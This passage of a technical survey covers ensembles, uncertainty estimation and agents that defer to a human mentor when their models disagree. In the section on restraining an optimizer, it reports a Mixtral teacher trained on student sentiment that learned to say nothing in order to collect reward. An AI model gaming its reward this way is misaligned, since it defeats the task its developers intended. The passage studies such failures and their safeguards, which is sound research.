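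Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, point out that ensembles remain vulnerable when their members have similar biases. They instead train one reward model with eight internal sub-networks, then merge these into a single network by taking a weighted average of their weights. They compared it with ensembles of four reward models trained with different seeds, using averaging and both of Coste and colleagues' cautious rules. Over 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the better versions of the merged model generally led to higher scores from a gold model than any of these ensembles. Those scores still declined after peaking, though by much less than with a single ordinary reward model.

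The comparison used weak reward models. On pairs of assistant answers, where guessing would score 50%, the ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer 44.6% of the time, the ensembles about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%. The methods might rank differently with stronger models. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may overrate the same text they do, as Eisenstein and colleagues' larger reward model seems to have done.

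Merging the experts, like averaging scores, cannot remove an error that every expert has learned. Fu and Xue expect merging to reduce variance when the experts' errors are diverse enough, but all eight experts start as copies of the same layers and learn from the same preferences.

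## Agents that ask for help when their models disagree

The agents in the previous section avoid an action when their models disagree. An agent can also let a person decide and learn from what the person does, but it needs a rule for when to ask. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that an agent can ask less and less often and still be safe, provided one of its models is true.

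### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Their agent is a mathematical ideal that nobody could run on a realistic problem. It starts with a class of *world-models*, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history of actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a plan is its average reward, with later rewards counting for less. The agent also has a class of models of its *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf. It gives every model some prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it then does the following:

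1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest value that any of these top models predicts. It selects the plan whose lowest value is highest, and calls that value $Y$.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates the value $X$ of acting like that mentor in that world.
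4. It draws a positive random number $Z$. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

Suppose the agent must choose between two doses of a drug and is sure that its mentor, a doctor, would give the high dose. Let $\beta$ be 0.95 and let $Z$ be uniform between 0 and 2.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of high dose | Value of standard dose |
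|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The first three models cover 98% of the posterior, so they are the top models. The lowest value among them is 0.1 for the high dose and 0.4 for the standard dose. The agent therefore plans to give the standard dose, and $Y = 0.4$. If it draws model 1 in the third step, $X$ is 0.8 and it asks with probability $0.4/2$, or 20%. Averaged over all four models, the chance of asking is about 17%.

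Now suppose all four models predict 0.8 for the high dose and 0.5 for the standard dose. Then $Y$ is 0.8 and $X$ cannot exceed it, so the agent gives the high dose without asking, even if that dose is dangerous. In general, if the top models are identical, none of them can assign the mentor's behaviour a higher value than the agent's selected plan. Unless $Y = 0$, the agent can then ask only if it draws a model from outside the top set, which has a probability of less than $1 - \beta$.

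### The two guarantees

Cohen and Hutter's first guarantee is that, in the long run, the value of the agent's own plan is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help goes to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

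The second guarantee, which concerns safety, is that for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but a program must be able to recognize it within the computing limits that define the class.

The proof uses a twin of the true environment. The twin makes the same predictions as the truth until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. While the event has not happened, no observation can separate the two, so the twin's weight stays in a fixed proportion to the weight of the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin remains among the top models, and any plan whose next action would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore selects a different plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.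 If the twin's prior weight is $w$, the probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

$$\frac{1 - \beta}{w}.$$

With $w = 0.001$, keeping this probability below 1% requires $\beta$ to be above 0.99999.

The twin addresses the earlier problem of two possible truths that fit the same data. If the set contains both, its models will disagree about the new event, and the agent will be cautious. But the agent will be equally cautious about harmless or useful new events, because every event has such a twin. A deep ensemble lacks this protection, since training doesn't favour a network that predicts disaster after an event missing from the data.

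### Merging of Top Opinions

The performance guarantee rests on a lemma that Cohen and Hutter call Merging of Top Opinions. Let $P$ be the true model, $x_{<t}$ the observations so far and $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ the set of top models. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any future event. If $P$ is in the class, then with probability 1

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} d(P, Q \mid x_{<t}) = 0.$$

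The predictions of all the top models thus converge to those of the true model. The proof has three main steps. First, the true model's posterior weight does not approach zero. Second, every other model either converges to the true model in its predictions or loses all its weight in the limit. Third, the limits of the weights add up to 1, so no weight is lost along an infinite sequence of ever less likely models. After some time, the top set therefore contains only models that keep their weight, and these all converge to the true model in their predictions.

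When an agent acts, the lemma covers only what the agent will observe given how it behaves. The top models can still disagree about actions the agent never takes, which is how the twin remains among them.

Under this premise, the agent can safely stop asking once its top models agree on its own behaviour. Without it, the first step of the proof fails, and the top models can converge on each other rather than on the truth, just as posteriors generally concentrate on the closest wrong model. In the earlier coin example, the coin is fair, but the two models give heads a probability of 0.6 and 0.8. After 100 tosses, the 0.6 model alone holds more than 95% of the posterior, so it is the only top model.

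Now suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 on heads and 0.1 on tails. The bet is worth 0.55, but under the top model it is worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64$. With one top model, the worst case is that model's forecast, so the agent takes the bet. A mentor who knows that the coin is fair would take the sure reward, but the agent doesn't ask, because it values the mentor's choice at only 0.6. The agent sees the result of every toss and still never corrects itself, because further tosses only favor the 0.6 model over the 0.8 model.

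### An imitator that asks as often as its models disagree

The pessimistic agent responds to disagreement about the values of plans. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent whose probability of asking for help is a measure of disagreement among its models. It receives no reward and tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Its models are possible policies of the demonstrator, and a model counts as a top model if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it.

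The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability,

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi} \pi(a),$$

where the minimum is over the top models. For two models and two actions, this might give:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
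| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Imitator acts alone | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For two models, the chance of asking, $\theta$, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which here is $(0.3 + 0.3)/2$, or 30%. With any number of models, $\theta$ is zero only if they all give the same probabilities. If both models predict (0.7, 0.3) but the demonstrator never takes action 1, the imitator takes it 70% of the time and never asks.

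The guarantees again assume that the true model is in the class. If it is also among the top models, the lowest probability that any top model assigns to an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own, so the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. They also prove that the sum of $\theta^3$ over all time has finite expected value, so requests for help become rarer.

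The bound on that sum is very loose. With two actions, $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, the bound is about $5 \times 10^{19}$. These values keep the true model in the top set with 99% probability. The imitator could ask for help at every step, for longer than anyone would run it, and still stay within the bound. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's dependence on the prior weight is a weakness.

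In their simulation, the imitator asked for help far less than this. A travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients and decides on four features for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant should serve unfamiliar local dishes. Each model assigns a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to the employee asking for each feature for each client, which gives 531,441 models. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which needed a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

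The employee's true policy was one of the 531,441 models. Suppose instead that one client never wants unfamiliar dishes, so the employee never requests them. The closest probability available in the models is 1/3. With the value of $\alpha$ in the simulation, the alternative of 2/3 drops out of the top set after about 47 demonstrations for this client. The top models then agree on 1/3, so disagreement about this feature no longer gives the imitator a reason to ask for help. When it acts alone, it sends the client to a restaurant with unfamiliar dishes a third of the time.

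### Using the imitator to restrain an optimizer

The KL penalty described for reward models keeps a trained language model close to the original. If the original only imitates people whom the developers trust, a model that stays close to it may still act unlike those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a careful Bayesian imitator in a new situation must assign some probability to actions those people would never take, and that an optimizer can exploit this.

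They demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained it to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (about 14 or 29 bits). The trained teacher often said nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and preferred the original model to the trained one 85% of the time with the 10-nat limit and 89% with the 20-nat limit.

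Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator, which averages its models' predictions, with a cautious one that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its top models. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action. One model, with 90% of the weight, correctly gives the action a probability of zero, and the other gives it 1%. The ordinary imitator gives it 0.1%, so an optimizer can commit to the action with a KL divergence of about 10 bits from that imitator. The cautious imitator gives it zero, which makes the divergence infinite and rules the action out. But if both models give it 1%, both imitators do too, and the divergence is only 6.6 bits. The theorem behind the proposal therefore assumes that the true demonstrator is among the top models. If it is, any policy whose KL divergence from the cautious imitator is within a given limit is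 also within that limit of the demonstrator.

### A class of all computable models

One way to defend the premise is to choose a class so large that the truth is very unlikely to lie outside it. Cohen and Hutter suggest, roughly, every environment that a program with access to random numbers can simulate, and they say this would make the assumption "innocuous". Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar for imitation, with a prior that halves a policy's weight for each extra bit in its program.

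This works in theory. The class would lack the true model only if no program could simulate the environment or the demonstrator. It would also contain the twins that the safety proof needs.

The objection is that nobody can calculate with such a class. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text. A demonstrator whose shortest program has 1,000 bits would have a prior weight of about $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be smaller still. Cohen and colleagues reply that a period of pure demonstration can raise this weight quickly, since the weight roughly doubles whenever half the models confidently predict the wrong action. A larger weight improves the bounds but doesn't make the posterior easier to compute. Cohen and Hutter accept intractability in exchange for generality and hope that better methods for approximate Bayesian reasoning will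 carry over to their agent.

Any practical approximation replaces the huge class with a much smaller set of models found by some search. The guarantees then apply only if that set contains the truth, which is the original problem. Cohen and colleagues largely concede this in the imitation paper. They call the assumption infeasible in many contexts because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator will still avoid bad events if the best model in the class does. They may be right, but in the restaurant example the best model in the class makes the mistake that matters.

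In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues say that an ensemble might be a step towards a usable version, but that they are "reluctant to endorse this" where catastrophes are possible. They would want a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant modes of the posterior, meaning all the distinct explanations that the data leave plausible. Networks that differ only in their random seeds are unlikely to meet this standard because they share many inductive biases. An imitation learner by Menda and colleagues, which defers to a demonstrator when an ensemble disagrees, was more robust in tests, but those tests used environments that restart after a failure.

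### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) objects to the Bayesian approach on the same two grounds. The prior must contain the true world-model or an approximation of it, and the posterior must be tractable. A finite set of possible environments would satisfy both conditions, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell consider that assumption unrealistic in many settings. Their own agent needs no model of the world. At each step it sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. The payoff, which the agent never observes, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step.

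They still assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension, two measures of how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be random enough that they cannot concentrate on a few points. Such a class can be infinite, unlike the finite sets of environments that Plaut and colleagues criticize.

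They also assume *local generalization*, which means that copying what the mentor did on a similar input is nearly as good as asking again. If $\mu(x, a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ on input $x$, and $m(x)$ is the mentor's action, then for some constant $L$

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The algorithm decides whether to ask mainly by distance, and it never measures disagreement. It picks one policy at random, favouring those that have matched the mentor's past answers, and looks up that policy's action. Among its earlier distance-triggered requests, it then finds the nearest input on which the mentor chose the same action. If that input is too far from the current one, it asks. It also asks at random times so that it can keep scoring the policies. Unanimity therefore doesn't stop it from asking, just as it wouldn't silence the grower's distance alarm in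 the germination example.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the run gets longer, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. That share can fall very slowly. With ten input features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on it is $T^{-1/42}$ after $T$ steps, or 0.72 after a million.

Their guarantee also fails if the mentor's policy is outside the class. The distance rule still limits the harm from each mistake, but the mistakes may never stop, so the total harm can keep growing. Plaut and colleagues prove that some restriction on the mentor's policy is necessary. If the policy can be arbitrarily complex, in the worst case any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the inputs into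 more regions than the agent has requests for help, and the right action in each region is independent of the others, so the agent can only guess in most regions.

Local generalization can also fail, depending on how the system represents its inputs. In the earlier example of a shared pretrained base, a yellow edible mushroom and a green poisonous one had identical representations, so the distance between them was zero. An agent that has asked about the yellow one can therefore classify the green one as edible without asking for help.

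## What can expose an error that the whole set shares

Engineers can expose a shared error by adding a member that doesn't make it, which turns the error into a disagreement. They can also bring in information that the members' predictions don't contain, such as labelled outcomes or the distances that Plaut and colleagues' agent uses.

### Members that differ by design

Engineers can widen a set by mixing architectures or varying the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. This only helps if the variation affects the error. In the straight-line example, adding one quadratic would expose the error at $x = 3$, because the lines predict about 2.83 there and the quadratic predicts about 9. In the plant example, giving each member a different amount of weight decay would achieve almost nothing, because any amount drives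 the salt weight towards zero.

Even models with very different designs can share many errors. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) combines a random forest, boosted decision trees and logistic regression to diagnose faults in machine bearings, and tests them on operating conditions left out of training. All three models agreed on 1,655 of 5,859 inputs, and 28.7% of those answers were wrong. When only two models supported the combined answer, it was wrong 72.9% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but about one in seven errors occurred when all three models agreed.

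Mixing designs can also mean leaving out stronger networks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, compared how well about 1,500 ensembles of four image classifiers predicted. When the members were equally good on average, mixed architectures did slightly better than four copies of one architecture. But the best ensembles combined the strongest individual networks, which made very similar predictions. An engineer who selects for accuracy will therefore tend to choose members that rarely disagree. The study did not measure how well disagreement warned of errors, so a mixed set could still be better for that purpose.

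*Randomised prior functions*, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed in 2018, build the variation into each member. Member $m$ is the sum of a network $g_m$ that learns and a network $p_m$ whose random weights never change:

$$f_m(x) = g_m(x) + \beta\, p_m(x).$$

Where there are labels, training adjusts $g_m$ until the sum fits them. Elsewhere, nothing makes $g_m$ cancel the random part, so the members' predictions differ. In the plant example, each member would have a fixed random salt weight. If these weights have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres per gram, the predicted heights for a plant with 1 gram of salt have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, which is about the size of the actual error. Weight decay cannot remove this disagreement, because it acts only on $g_m$.

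The engineer still has to choose the scale $\beta$, which again requires some idea of how much salt could matter. The method also gives no warning where labels exist but are wrong. With the faulty mushroom guidebook, training would make every member predict "edible" for the mislabelled species, whatever its random part.

### Training a member to disagree

Random variation may miss the one alternative that matters, so some methods search for it. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the first member in the usual way. The second member must fit the same labels but contradict the first on a collection of unlabelled inputs. Their method, D-BAT, trains the second member $h_2$ to minimize

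$$\underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(h_2(x), y)}_{\text{fit the labelled examples}} + \;\alpha \underbrace{\sum_{\tilde x} A(\tilde x)}_{\text{disagree on the unlabelled ones}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, $A$ measures agreement and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. If the two members give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that a mushroom is edible, then

$$A = -\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

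The expression in brackets is the chance that two labels, one drawn independently from each member's prediction, will differ. If both members give 0.9, this chance is 0.18 and $A$ is 1.71. If the second member changes to 0.1, the chance rises to 0.82 and $A$ falls to 0.20. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so unlabelled photographs are enough to compute $A$.

Suppose the first network classifies mushrooms by whether the photograph shows a blue tray. The unlabelled collection includes edible mushrooms on blue trays and poisonous ones without trays. The second network needs another cue, such as the mushroom's shape, to disagree with the first on these photographs while still fitting the labelled ones.

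In their main experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues used training data with a built-in shortcut of this kind. Each handwritten digit had its own colour in training, but the colours were random in testing. Two further datasets placed a digit beside a picture of clothing or a vehicle. The digit and the picture predicted the label equally well in training, but only the picture did in testing. The last row gives results for cancer detection in tissue images, which had no artificial shortcut. The test images came from a hospital that was not in the training data. The D-BAT columns give the accuracy of the better of two members.

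| Images | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit beside clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit beside vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

(The last figure for coloured digits comes from an easier test with five digits, on which ordinary training scored 27.1%.)

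On the coloured digits, an ordinary first member labels about 12% of the test pictures correctly and the second about 90%, so the two must disagree on at least 78% of them. Two ordinary networks would both have relied on colour. The gain was smaller when the unlabelled images were less suitable, and it was less than one percentage point on photographs of household objects, which had no built-in shortcut.

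Disagreement between the two members does not show which is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) adds a step that uses a few new labels to choose between models that disagree. The method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads, that all fit the labelled data. It trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled inputs, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would still rely on the same feature. DivDis then requests labels for the inputs on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right.

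Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the training data, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land behind it. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest.

| Method, two members or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen with new labels | 36.0% |
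| DivDis | 82.4% |

The new labels barely helped the ordinary ensemble, presumably because both members relied on the background. The labels were useful only after training had produced a head that relied on the bird.

DivDis and D-BAT both depend on the mix of unlabelled inputs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) analyses a simple two-class problem where the shortcut is right for some of these inputs. A version of DivDis finds the true function only if the shortcut is right for exactly half of them. With that same mix, D-BAT's second member gives the opposite answer to the first, even where the first is right. Real networks can do better than this analysis suggests. In the clothing test, the digit matched the label in about half of the unlabelled pictures, and D-BAT still reached 94.8%.

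Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a poor choice of unlabelled data can create a new shortcut. If all the unlabelled mushroom photographs were taken at dusk, the second network could use the tray rule on daylight photographs and reverse it on dusk ones. It would then disagree with the first network on every dusk photograph without learning anything about mushrooms.

Neither method can expose the faulty guidebook, since every member has to fit its labels.

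### Agreement that survives a search for dissent

Members with the same inductive bias often agree even when a plausible alternative fits the data equally well. If a search for such an alternative fails, their agreement is stronger evidence. Pagliardini and colleagues' argument for D-BAT shows why. If the true function fits the training labels, it is one of the functions the search is looking through. Therefore

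$$\Pr[h_1 \text{ is wrong}] \;\le\; \max_{h \text{ fits the labels}} \Pr[h_1 \text{ and } h \text{ disagree}],$$

where both probabilities are over new inputs. If no function that fits the labels disagrees with $h_1$ on more than 3% of new inputs, $h_1$ is wrong on at most 3% of them.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's test for linear classifiers carries out this search completely for one input at a time by trying each label. Training a neural network to disagree finds only one function, which may disagree with $h_1$ much less than the maximum. Pagliardini and colleagues treat that function's disagreement as approximately equal to the maximum, which is reasonable only if the search works well.

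Even an imperfect search for models that disagree can make agreement stronger evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a set's answer is right on 90% of inputs, and an ordinary ensemble agrees on 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. After the search, the set agrees on 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of agreed answers that are right rises from about 93% to about 99%.

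| | Ordinary ensemble | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the set agrees | 91.5% | 73% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| Inputs with a false alarm | 4.5% | 18% |

The agreed answers are much more reliable, but there are four times as many false alarms. If a person has to check each alarm, the extra work could outweigh the benefit of having fewer errors.

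The search covers only functions that the learner can represent and find. In the germination example, every threshold that fits the four trials predicts germination at 45 degrees, so a search among thresholds finds no disagreement there. A search that also includes rules with an upper limit finds one that fits the trials and predicts failure. But it would find that rule whether or not heat kills the seeds, because the four trials are consistent with both possibilities.

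Making the class as large as possible doesn't solve the problem either. A flexible enough network can fit all the training labels and still give any answer on a new input, so an unrestricted search would find disagreement everywhere. Pagliardini and colleagues search for alternatives among the simplest functions that fit the training labels. This limits false alarms, but it relies on the true function being fairly simple for the network to learn.

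### When forced disagreement harms accuracy

In their 2023 study, Abe and colleagues also trained 574 ensembles to encourage or discourage disagreement, using four measures of it. Encouraging disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in another 29%. For three ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% with moderate encouragement and to 70.2% with strong encouragement.

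They attribute this to the extra disagreement occurring mostly on inputs that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. If all the members are right and nearly certain, at least one must become less certain before they can disagree. Large networks are right and confident on most familiar inputs, so increasing disagreement can harm their predictions more than those of small networks.

These results are evidence against rewarding disagreement on the labelled training inputs, as Abe and colleagues did. D-BAT encourages disagreement only on separate unlabelled inputs, which can reduce accuracy less. In one of Pagliardini and colleagues' tests, accuracy on familiar photographs was 91.2% with D-BAT and 92% with an ordinary deep ensemble. On pictures of unfamiliar objects, the ordinary ensemble often gave its chosen class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities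 were below 0.7. This suggests that D-BAT makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect with a small loss of accuracy, though its training also included unlabelled pictures of other objects.

### Predicting the error directly

Labelled examples that the set did not learn from can reveal an error even if no member dissents. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, use them to train a second model that predicts the first model's errors. DEUP stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, and its basic version has four steps:

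1. Train the main model and hold back some labelled examples.
2. Record the main model's loss on each held-back example.
3. Train a second model, $e(x)$, to predict this loss from the input.
4. For a new input, subtract an estimate of the noise, $a(x)$, from the predicted loss.

The result, $u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$, estimates the loss that a perfect predictor would have avoided. For squared error, this avoidable loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average outcome. It therefore includes approximation error and estimation bias, which the variance among ensemble members leaves out. The main model can be a single network or the average of an ensemble.

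The straight line fitted to $y = x^2$ shows which errors this method can catch. The table assumes that the second model learns the average loss perfectly between 0 and 1, where there are held-back examples, and predicts the same loss for all larger inputs as it does at $x = 1$. The noise variance is 0.01.

| Input | Predicted squared loss | After subtracting noise | Implied error | Actual error |
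|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| $x = 0.5$ | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| $x = 3$ | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.17 | 6.17 |

DEUP detects the shared misfit inside the training range, where the lines hardly disagree. At $x = 3$, outside that range, it has no errors to learn from, and its estimate is far too low.

The noise estimate must come from somewhere other than the faulty model. The straight line's own noise estimate includes the misfit, so subtracting it would reduce the average uncertainty estimate over the training range to zero. Lahlou and colleagues suggest measuring the noise by repeating observations at the same input. When that isn't possible, they leave the noise in the estimate. This overstates the uncertainty, but the estimate can still rank inputs by uncertainty if the noise is similar everywhere.

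An engineer can prepare the second model for unfamiliar inputs by creating some artificially. For a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, Lahlou and colleagues trained temporary models on some classes and recorded those models' errors on the other classes. They also gave the second model an estimate of how densely the training data covered each input, and the variance from another uncertainty method, DUE. They then compared the predicted uncertainty with the actual loss on pictures of house numbers.

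| Method | Rank correlation with actual loss | Chance of ranking a house number above a familiar photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

DEUP ranked the errors best, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.426 with them, so many large errors still got low scores. It was no better than a deep ensemble at separating images of house numbers from familiar photographs. In a separate test on cancer drug combinations, the ensemble consistently underestimated its errors, while DEUP's estimates were about the right size.

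The version with density and variance estimates takes about as much computation as training five networks. It also needs the main model's errors on examples that model wasn't trained on, which means holding back labels or retraining on parts of the data. Most importantly, those errors must resemble the ones that will matter later. If every held-back mushroom photograph has the same tray cue as the training photographs, the second model learns to predict that the networks make no errors. If the held-back labels come from the faulty guidebook, it learns to predict a low loss for the mislabelled species.

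### Setting intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction also uses held-back errors, but it produces an interval with a guarantee instead of an estimate for each input. Suppose an engineer holds back 99 labelled examples and records the size of the set's error on each. If a new example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. Adding and subtracting that value around each new prediction gives an interval that contains the truth at least 90% of the time.

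This argument holds even if the model is wrong and its members all agree. If three thermometers all read two degrees too high, checking them against an accurate instrument gives an error of two degrees every time. The conformal interval then extends two degrees either side of their reading, so it contains the true temperature even though the thermometers agree exactly. Without noise, every error is the same, so the engineer would also notice the fault and could correct it.

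*Quantifying Uncertainty in Climate Projections with Conformal Ensembles* (Harris and Sriver, 2024) states the guarantee for a general version of the method. With $n$ held-back examples and a target coverage of $1 - \alpha$, the chance that the prediction set contains the truth is between $1 - \alpha$ and $1 - \alpha + 1/n$. With 200 examples, that chance is at most half a percentage point above the target.

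But this guarantee is an average over all inputs. In the earlier example of unanimity, a common cause makes every member wrong on 5% of inputs. A method with 95% coverage could meet its target while missing the truth on exactly those inputs. For numerical predictions, the simple version also makes every interval equally wide, so the widths don't show which inputs have large errors. An engineer can scale the widths by disagreement or by DEUP's estimate, but the guarantee is still an average.

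The recorded and future errors must also be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. For the straight line, 90% intervals based on inputs between 0 and 1 extend about 0.2 on either side of the prediction. At $x = 3$, the interval is roughly 2.6 to 3.0, but the true value is 9. Labels from the new conditions would correct the width, but collecting them may be impossible or dangerous.

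Harris and Sriver combine about 30 physics-based climate models into one prediction of monthly temperature, using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, as the truth. They use past errors to set the uncertainty of projections up to 2099, which assumes that the relationship between models and observations stays roughly the same. That assumption may not hold because the conditions of interest lie in the future.

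To test this, they left out one climate model at a time and treated its simulation as the real climate. Their intervals were more reliable than the usual ones based on the spread between models, at all time horizons and in most places. This is evidence that the method can cope with differences between models. However, the stand-in for the real climate is also a climate model, so the test can't reveal future errors that all the models share. A set's errors can also grow after the period used to measure them, as they did for the AI climate models after 2014.

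### Distance from the training data

At $x = 3$, an engineer can at least see that the input is outside the training range. Tangsali and colleagues point out that ensemble disagreement doesn't explicitly compare an input with the training inputs, so it rises on unfamiliar inputs only if the members respond to them differently. A distance-based alarm makes this comparison directly and can go off even when the members all agree. It would flag the seed at 45 degrees and the plant in salty soil, but not the mislabelled mushrooms, which look just like those in the training data.

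The distance between two images' raw pixels has little to do with what the images show, so methods usually measure distance between features learned by a network. DUQ, for example, compares an input's features with a typical point for each class. DUE fits a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data, to the features. In Lahlou and colleagues' comparison, the rank correlation with actual loss was 0.376 for DUQ and 0.378 for DUE, no better than the deep ensemble's 0.381. Both methods need only one network for prediction, so they can still save computation.

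Learned features can also discard the difference that matters, as with the yellow and green mushrooms that the shared pretrained base could not distinguish. A second measure based on the original photograph could help, but it would also respond to irrelevant differences in lighting or background.

The scale used to measure distance also matters. In one of Lahlou and colleagues' examples, a Gaussian process was fitted to points on both sides of a gap in a curve. Its uncertainty band in the gap was too narrow to contain the true curve. After five more points were added, its uncertainty was close to zero everywhere, including where it was still wrong. A Gaussian process's uncertainty grows with distance from the data at a rate that depends on its smoothness assumption, so a wrong assumption can make an unfamiliar input look safe.

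A distance alarm detects unfamiliar inputs, not errors. A strict threshold therefore stops the system from using correct extrapolations, while a loose one misses dangerous inputs close to the training data.

### Adding a term for the model's error

Engineers can also include the possibility of shared error in the model itself. Kennedy and O'Hagan did this for computer simulations in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In a slightly simplified form, they write an observation as

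$$y = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the simulator's output for settings $\theta$, $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise, and $\delta$ is the *discrepancy*, the part of the truth that the simulator misses even with its best settings. They give $\delta$ a Gaussian process prior and learn about it from observations. The factor $\kappa$ that Sansom and colleagues apply to the spread of climate models serves a similar purpose.

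With the straight line as the simulator, the discrepancy is $x^2 - x + 1/6$. Observations between 0 and 1 can determine it well in that range, which corrects the shared misfit. Far outside the range, a standard Gaussian process returns to its prior, which usually has a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. An engineer who based that standard deviation on the misfit in the training range would set it to about 0.07, but the error at $x = 3$ is more than 80 times as large.

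An engineer who knows that the simulator gets worse outside the tested range can use a wider prior there. The predictions will then show more uncertainty in untested conditions, even if every member of the ensemble agrees. However, the engineer has to choose the width by judgement, and a prior that is too wide makes the predictions useless.

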